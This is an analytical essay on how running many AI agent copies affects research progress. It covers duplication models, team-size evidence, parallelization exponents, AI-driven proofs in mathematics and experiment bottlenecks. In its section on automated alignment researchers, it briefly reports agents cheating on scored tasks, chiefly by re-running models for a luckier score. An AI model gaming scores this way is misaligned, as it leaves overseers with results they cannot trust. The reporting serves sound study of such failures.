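A model by the economist Gabrovski shows how duplication would grow with the number of researchers. Companies choose among possible projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and all of them choose at random in the same way. The number of companies on each project then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random, independent events. If there are M projects and N companies, the expected number of projects that at least one company pursues is close to:

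M × (1 − e^(−N/M))

With 1,000 equally attractive projects, replacing companies with AI agents gives these results:

| Agents | Different projects pursued | Projects per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | Almost 1,000 | 0.10 |

The first tenfold increase in agents multiplies the number of projects by 6.6, which corresponds to λ = 0.82. The second multiplies it by only 1.6, which corresponds to λ = 0.20. In this model, λ falls as the number of agents grows, so a value that economists measured while a field doubled or tripled in size would be far too high for a thousandfold increase. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a second attempt at the same project as worthless, even though the first may fail.

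Copies of one model fit the assumption that everyone chooses in the same way better than companies do, but they may also favor the same projects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents pick at random from the same 100 projects, and the other 100 agents pick at random from the remaining 900. They would pursue about 195 different projects, compared with 632 if every agent picked at random from all 1,000. A single owner, unlike rival companies, can prevent this overlap by giving each agent a different project from a list, so that all 1,000 are pursued. Somebody has to be able to write that list, which is easy when the projects are chemicals to look up but hard when they are ideas that nobody has had yet.

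### Large teams and small teams

Researchers now work in larger groups than they used to. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science and engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. By the end of the period, a paper by a team in those fields was 6.3 times as likely as one by a single author to receive at least 1,000 citations.

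This doesn't mean that adding people makes a project better. Promising projects attract people and money, and each author has colleagues who may cite the paper. Teams may also have grown because one person can no longer learn enough. A 2009 study by Benjamin Jones, cited by Fort and colleagues, found that inventors start later and work in larger teams as knowledge accumulates. This Jones also co-wrote the study of teams, but the growth model is by a different Jones. That reason for teamwork is weaker for AI, since each copy has broad knowledge of many fields.

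Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, asked what kind of work teams of different sizes produce. They used data on more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure of disruption uses later works that cite a paper, its sources or both:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here, i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the sources. D is 1 if the paper completely replaces what came before, and −1 if everyone who cites it also cites its sources. As teams grew from one member to 50, the typical paper fell by 70 percentiles in the ranking for disruption, the typical patent by 30 and the typical software project by 50. Much of the difference remained when the researchers compared the same person's work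 in small and large teams, so it can't be explained only by different people joining large teams.

The main criticism of the measure is that it depends on how many sources a paper cites. Suppose that, of 100 later works, 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources. D is then 0.4. If the same paper had cited more sources, 20 of the 60 works might also cite one of the new sources, and another 50 works might cite a new source but not the paper. D would then be zero, although the discovery is the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists have pushed scores down over time. If large teams cite more, the same bias would make them look less disruptive. Missing data can instead push scores up, because a paper whose sources are absent from the database gets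 the maximum score of 1 once it is cited.

Even if the finding is correct, it offers limited reassurance about dangerous research. Reproducing an existing weapon takes development work, which large teams appear to do well. The finding is more relevant to projects that need a new approach. For those, an owner of 1,000 agents might do better with 200 teams of five than with one enormous team, although human teams also differ from one another because they have different members.

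### Do the human numbers apply to copies?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that historical estimates understate how productive parallel work would be for AI. When spending on a field rises, researchers' salaries rise too, so the money buys fewer additional people than it seems to. The average quality of researchers also tends to fall as the field grows, because the new recruits are less suited to the work. AI copies wouldn't bid up wages and would all be equally good.

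These effects could be large. Suppose spending rises tenfold and salaries double, so that a field has five times as many researchers. If they didn't duplicate each other's work at all, progress would be five times as fast, but comparing progress with spending would give an exponent of only 0.7. If each newcomer were also only three-quarters as productive as the original researchers, progress would be four times as fast and the exponent would be 0.6. The true exponent for identical copies would be 1 in both cases.

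Some evidence supports both parts of the argument. Sequeira and Neves found higher exponents in studies that measured research by labour, as one would expect if rising salaries distort the spending figures. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls when more people of varying ability move into research. But many economists, including Bloom and colleagues, already adjust spending for pay, so the salary correction doesn't apply to their results. Chips are also in limited supply, so a rush to run more copies could raise chip prices just as a rush for researchers raises salaries.

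Hiring more people also raises the chance of finding someone extraordinary, while adding copies of a model does not. Jones quotes the economist William Petty, who pointed out in 1682 that an exceptionally ingenious person is more likely to turn up among four million people than among 400. Hiring more people may lower their average ability, but anyone can use an extraordinary person's discovery once it exists. A million copies of a model have the same average ability as one copy. They can still get lucky, but their attempts resemble each other more than people's do, and copies that voted or debated had very small effective team sizes.

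Estimates from human research also include a lot of duplication between competitors. Patent races and failures that competitors keep secret lower λ for an industry, but they don't show how well a single organization could divide its own work. A single directed programme, such as the Manhattan Project, may get more from additional researchers than the economy-wide average suggests. A group of AI agents with one owner resembles such a programme more than an industry, and the owner can copy one agent's discovery to the rest immediately. Rival states or companies that each ran their own agents would still duplicate each other's work.

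These differences have opposing effects, and no study has yet measured the net result. An estimate would also have to separate the number of copies from their ability. Cunningham and colleagues represent effective AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by capability raised to some power. They describe the link between capability and research effort as the hardest part of their model to measure, and suggest studying how much AI speeds up whole research projects.

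If λ does turn out to be low for copies, an owner could avoid part of the problem by running fewer copies at higher speed. Davidson makes this point too, since a single researcher who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. At Anthropic's fast-mode prices, 1,000 ordinary copies cost as much per hour as 200 copies running 2.5 times as fast. If thinking were the only thing that took time, progress relative to a single ordinary copy would be:

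| λ | 1,000 ordinary copies | 200 fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 102 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 500 times |

The fast copies are the better choice if λ is below about 0.57. Most of the human estimates are lower than that, although λ may well be above 0.57 for a team whose agents can easily divide the work.

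## What have large agent teams achieved where checking an answer is cheap?

Mathematics is close to the best case for running many copies of an AI, because agents need only computers to do it and software can check the answer. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Writing a proof in Lean was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026), but several recent AI proofs have come with a Lean version. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, which is much less work than reading the whole argument.

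### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out smooth could develop a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. If it did, the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth.

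OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its result. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had begun training a much stronger model four days earlier, and they used it to run agents on every open prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and exchanged messages within them. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

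One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). When a group solved it, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new instructions. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can repeat that check on the published code.

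The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or one message per 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work alone. They almost certainly didn't read most of each other's messages. Even at 100 tokens per message, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens to get through them all, about 20 times as much as it wrote.

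Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that this text would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, not counting what the agents read. A state or a large company could easily pay that.

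### The smaller run on the Euler equations

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time to a proof | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | 5,000 | 880,000 |

The last row multiplies the number of agents by the number of hours. This product overstates the work on Navier–Stokes, because many agents joined only after the Euler solution. The Euler run took about 50 hours, so the concentrated effort that followed can't have lasted more than about 38 hours.

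OpenAI gives no token count for the Euler run. If its agents wrote at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. Even if the true cost were twice that, it would be less than $100,000. A small group could afford a run of this size, but couldn't have done this one because OpenAI had not released the model.

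The problems in the table were different, and the agents on the harder one started with the solution to the easier one, so the table doesn't measure what a hundred times as many agents can do. OpenAI reported no attempt at Navier–Stokes with 100 or 1,000 agents. A smaller team might have failed, or might have found the same proof a week later.

### What else contributed to the proof?

During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model once it became available, so some of the late progress may have come from better agents rather than more of them. People also made several important decisions, choosing to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, supplying the Euler solution and deciding when groups should receive each other's insights. OpenAI reported no solutions to the other prize problems, though it took agents off them before the 88 hours ended.

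The agents also had a promising strategy to work from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had found a way to build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of layers, none of which breaks down by itself. By 2023, they had used it on a version of the Euler equations. But combining the layers needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on theirs, though the last step, which the agents completed, was still very hard.

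OpenAI's knowledge of a rival effort is disputed. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been pursuing the same strategy, and Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied this and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. However, the pair had put all their drafts into Codex, and OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

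The rumour was useful even if no mathematics leaked. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "curious if ours could do it too". News that a problem has a solution makes it much less risky to spend millions of dollars looking for one. Willison notes a similar effect in computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has observed that the rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it with agents. People who want to reproduce an existing weapon already know that it can work, so they have the same advantage.

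### Was it the number of agents or their ability?

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for about a year with AI models that they guided closely. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI's agents solved the version without an outside force in about two days, but they ran on a stronger model than the ones the pair used for most of the year. We therefore can't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of running a hundred copies.

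On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof language and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One mathematician and a strong model therefore solved a problem at least as famous as Navier–Stokes, with no reported use of 10,000 agents.

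We don't have a count of the Claude instances involved, though, so we can't assume that the run was small. We also can't work out the number from the length of the proof. At 500 tokens per page, a single instance writing at Claude Fable 5.2's speed could produce 250,000 pages in about 15 days, but finding the proof must have taken much more text than writing it down. The attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, is a better documented example of few people and close guidance. Claude found it while working with one researcher.

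The models' ability probably mattered more to these proofs than the number of copies. AI companies could already run thousands of copies of earlier models, but the problems stayed open until stronger models arrived. However, nobody has reported giving 10,000 copies of an earlier model the same problem, hints and budget, which weakens this argument. A proper test would give the same unsolved problem to 100 copies and to 10,000 copies of one unchanged model, several times each, without human guidance.

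### Automated alignment researchers

In most research, the nearest thing to a proof checker is a numerical score. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents on research scored this way. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These behaviours included deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth.

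Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submit it for scoring. It then posted the result on a forum for the other four. Each test was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

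closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only one.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on tests that the agents had never seen. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic. The 28 human researchers were experienced in safety, covered seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours to come up with an idea. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it was partly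 due to luck. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips for training.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of agents, so their study provides little evidence of how much five agents achieve that one can't. Their closest comparison was a test on sycophancy with the forum removed. The share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

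Running five agents also produced less variety than one might expect. They used the same basic technique in 98% of their methods on sycophancy and 95% on power seeking. Scores kept rising anyway, and teams with a wider range of ideas did no better. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either. Refining a familiar method evidently works well when a score comes back within the hour. In two further runs, agents could use only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These runs did at least as well on the target tests, but in open-ended conversations one of the resulting models behaved much better than models from the usual runs and the other behaved worse.

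A score is also a weaker verifier than Lean. Monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had run the same model again hoping to get a better score by chance, which wouldn't work with Lean because a false proof fails every time. The scoring also missed side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could detect only a large loss. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that at least some of the damage was real.

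Results like these may not carry over to safety questions that have no score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents working on such questions could lead researchers to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Naam argued in October 2026 that extra agents mainly help by finishing many tasks sooner, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If so, millions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs, and running more copies would do little to make AI improve itself explosively.

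To support this, Naam plots the gains from adding agents measured in experiments alongside the gains assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Each curve is scaled so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. The curves already differ substantially at 100 agents, and at a billion the assumed gain is orders of magnitude larger than the gain Naam projects from experiments.

The second comparison depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. These three invented curves show how much:

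| Shape of the curve | Gain at 10 agents | At 100 | At a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (1 − 1/N) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Logarithm of N | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Square root of N | 1 | 4.2 | About 14,600 |

The highest curve is less than four times the lowest at 100 agents, but more than 10,000 times the lowest at a billion. A modest error in fitting the results of small teams would therefore greatly change the forecast for very large ones. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. The quantity on the vertical axis also matters, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and has to level off, while a rate of progress has no such maximum. Plotting the two on the same chart would exaggerate the difference between them.

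In some results, teams do more than save time. In experiments by Park and colleagues, teams of five that shared their findings usually solved a puzzle game that 64 separate attempts had failed to solve. *s³* points out that when a task splits the necessary information between agents, they have to exchange messages, however many agents there are. The paper trains agents to cooperate in groups of four, then tests them in groups of up to 16 to see whether the skill carries over to larger teams. If this kind of training works, curves measured on untrained teams will understate what teams can do.

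In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, writes of having expected that people would need to work out carefully how to organize groups of agents, but now thinks that models can learn to do it themselves. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggesting that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents with abilities beyond those of any single model. They compare this to the evolution of multicellular life and of human culture. But cells and people specialize, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ten-thousandth copy of the same model would add.

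The philosopher Toby Ord agrees with Naam that speed is the main reason to use many agents, but finds less severe diminishing returns (summarized in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). A team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, so each member wrote half as many as the single agent and the team could finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, a parallelization exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower exponent because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

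If Ord's range held for 10,000 agents, they would work 81 to 625 times as fast as one. The 88 hours on Navier–Stokes would then replace between ten months and six years of work by a single agent. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small teams that produced Ord's range, and it assumes that a single agent could keep making progress for years. Still, it shows that Naam can be right about speed without the effect being small. For anyone racing a rival, or trying to act before a defence is ready, finishing six years sooner may determine whether they succeed.

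However, nobody would leave one agent running for six years while better models came out. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models are improving so steadily. This improvement also limits how much time copies can save. If a model due in six months could solve the problem alone in a week, 10,000 copies of the current model would bring the answer forward by about six months, however long a single copy would have taken.

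## What happens when thinking is cheap and experiments are not?

Most research outside mathematics needs experiments as well as thinking. Extra AI instances supply only the thinking, so their value depends on how much thinking can replace experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. An oil company can study its survey data for longer and drill fewer test wells, so thinking and drilling are partly substitutes. But it can't learn how much oil a field holds without drilling any wells, so they are also partly complements.

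### A simple model

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a team that spends its money well will use about σ% more thinking per experiment. A standard formula, called a production function, then gives the rate of progress, Y, from the amount of thinking, T, and the number of experiments, E, all measured relative to today's level:

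Y = (½T^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and with experiments fixed at today's level, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/r) times its present rate. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × E, which grows without limit as T grows.

| Amount of thinking | Progress if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.8 | If σ = 1 |
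|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 14 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/T), which is Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work can be divided. This fits a project that alternates between thinking and waiting for results. When σ is above 1, research could continue without experiments.

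The weights matter as much as the elasticity. If thinking had a weight of 90% rather than 50%, the ceiling would be 10 times at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 times at σ = 0.8.

T measures useful thinking, which grows more slowly than the number of copies if they duplicate each other's work. With a parallelization exponent of 0.4, a thousand copies do only 16 times as much useful thinking as one. At σ = 0.8 and equal weights, that would make progress about three times as fast, compared with 8.3 times if every copy counted in full.

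### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a fuller model of this kind. (He also co-wrote the study of team sizes. The growth model is by a different Jones.) In the model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and a team divides a fixed budget among them to make as much progress as it can. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The elasticity between tasks measures that last factor.

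In the main example, the elasticity is 0.5 and machines of all kinds, from computers to microscopes, account for a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. This is the product of two gains of 1.5 times each. The machines' tasks no longer slow the project, and the money that paid for machines can buy 1.5 times as much human work. A team that can't quickly buy more of whatever is scarce gets only the first gain. Better software doesn't replace a particle accelerator, so AI may be able to do only some of the machines' tasks. If it can do half of them, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by 44%, even with both gains.

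Progress can accelerate much more if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to a field where machines start with half the tasks:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Progress if machines become 100 times as productive | If their productivity is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 3.4 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 6.8 times | 9 times |
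| 90% | 59 times | 225 times |

Running more copies provides more AI labour for tasks the AI can already do, which at best moves a project from the middle column to the right-hand one. Moving down the table requires more capable models, or robots that can do physical work. In the top three rows, extra copies help only a little.

Jones applies this to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of brilliant AI instances that think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Even they would not make progress in a field ten times as fast if more than half of the research tasks people do in it can't be done on a computer. Jones expects potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

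These conclusions depend on an elasticity of about 0.5. Jones takes that value from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. However, the study compared teams made up of different people, so it shows how much a weaker colleague holds back a strong one. A shortage of experiments may hold back abundant thinking by a different amount.

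Jones also argues from past technology. In a minute, a computer can do a calculation for a large regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation may be a small part of the work. Even with an elasticity of 1, making 1% of the work a billion times as productive would speed up the whole by only 23%. If the calculation were 10% of the work, the speed-up would be eightfold, which is large enough that economists would probably have noticed it.

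### AI research as a test case

AI research is the best place to look for better evidence because its experiments run on chips, which companies can count. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers and asked how much faster progress would be with 900 times as much thinking if computation for experiments grew as usual. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times faster. In the equal-weights model, a speed-up of 2 implies an elasticity of 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 implies one of about 0.93. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost the whole range of possibilities, from a low ceiling on the speed-up to no ceiling.

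The same model can separate the effect of having 30 copies from the effect of their 30-fold speed, which the interviews didn't do. At an elasticity of 0.5, 30 copies at ordinary speed would make progress 1.9 times as fast, nearly as fast as in the full scenario. At 0.93, they would make it about 5 times as fast, a quarter of the full gain. Both figures assume that the copies don't duplicate each other's work. One interviewee doubted this and thought they might "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code.

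### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Naam compares a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's tokens per researcher with a rise of only 1.6-fold in experiments per researcher. The comparison is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. The report describes both trends but gives neither multiple in its text, so the multiples were presumably read off its charts. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Willison (2026) reads the chart as starting near zero in February. A 124-fold rise to $600 would have started at about $5 a day.

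Growth from almost nothing can produce a large multiple without adding much labour. OpenAI's count of working time is more informative. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. If an agent's day were worth a person's, total labour would have grown about fourfold since before agents. Fourfold still exceeds 1.6-fold, but the gap is much smaller.

The two trends also describe different groups. OpenAI's figures on AI use cover everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, while its experiment figures are averages per "active experimenter". If agents let more people run experiments, the total could rise quickly while the average hardly changed. On the other hand, OpenAI notes that its supply of chips also grew significantly, so agents may not have caused even the 1.6-fold rise.

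A more basic problem is that experiments are an input to research, and what matters is what researchers learn from them. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) lists them as an output, alongside lines of code. The comparison does suggest that extra thinking produced few extra experiments, but it can't show how much faster the research went.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Emberson of Epoch AI found that this use has recently been doubling about every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). But *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commentary on the November charts, points out that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, while tokens had risen about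 tenfold since July.

A shortage of chips is one likely reason. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models' experiments onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the fall. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect when chips are scarce.

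Human attention is another limit. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. The agents' performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models, even though some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day. Adding more copies can't solve the shortage of human attention, since each one would need supervising too.

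### Did the research itself go faster?

Two pieces of evidence come closer to measuring progress directly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to the best agents, and that the median answer was 40%. If output were proportional to headcount, and 60% of a team with agents got as much done as the whole team without them, agents would multiply output per person by 1.67. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and losing 40% of a team reduces its output by less than 40% if its members partly duplicate each other's work.

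The other comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic withheld it from publication.

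Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In Jones's model, if AI does a quarter of people's tasks, the speed-up is at most 4. A speed-up of 1.9 is well within that limit, but it would also fit a model with much weaker bottlenecks in which AI was only somewhat better than people at those tasks. We can't tell which model is right from one company's figure.

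Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's data should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had almost doubled the pace at one company, it should have had a large effect at the other too. This is a fair challenge to the figure of 1.9, but the flat number of experiments doesn't refute it. If agents helped researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress could double without more experiments.

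### Backlogs of untested ideas

If AI produces ideas faster than researchers can test them, untested ideas pile up. One of Forethought's interviewees said in 2024 that AI research already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so abundant thinking would not speed up the field enormously. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

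A longer list of ideas still helps someone who can pick the best one, but the AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with scientists about which ideas were good. Choosing which experiments to run therefore matters more when ideas are abundant.

### Can better thinking make each experiment count for more?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed discussing the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task, and what else limits progress when intelligence is very high. He accepts that experiments and other slow factors would hold AI back at first, but expects AI to find ways around them over time. A good researcher chooses an experiment that settles the question, stops it early if it is failing and notices what others miss in the results. These skills have the same effect in the production function as running more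 experiments, so they raise the ceiling that experiments set on progress.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed sharply about how much there was to gain. They estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with each improvement:

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
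| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

The researcher who expected progress to be 20 times as fast also expected the largest gain from smaller experiments, while the one with the lowest forecast expected almost none. One interviewee thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as possible, because the results are too noisy for more thought to help. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, in which case better choices could help a lot.

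Smaller experiments are attractive because they are limited mainly by the time needed to write the code, which AI can reduce. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee cited training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested it only on the smaller models could have discarded one of the field's most useful techniques.

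*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on experimental judgement. It tested AI models and human experts on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time.

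Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time two researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or more than fourfold.

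If this result held for real projects, it would be equivalent to running 2.3 times as many experiments. The ceiling in the equal-weights model would rise from 2 to 4.6 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to about 37 at 0.8. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. Models are therefore improving rapidly at reaching a good result with few experiments, but more slowly at reaching results that nobody has reached. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which probably suit AI better than most research does.

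The test also measures the judgement of one instance at a time, so it supports the claim that better models get more from each experiment, but it is little evidence of what a thousand copies of the same model would add. The copies could check every proposed experiment for faults before it ran, which would help most with the subtle mistakes that some of Forethought's interviewees thought were serious. But if the copies share a wrong idea about which experiment matters, their agreement won't reveal it.

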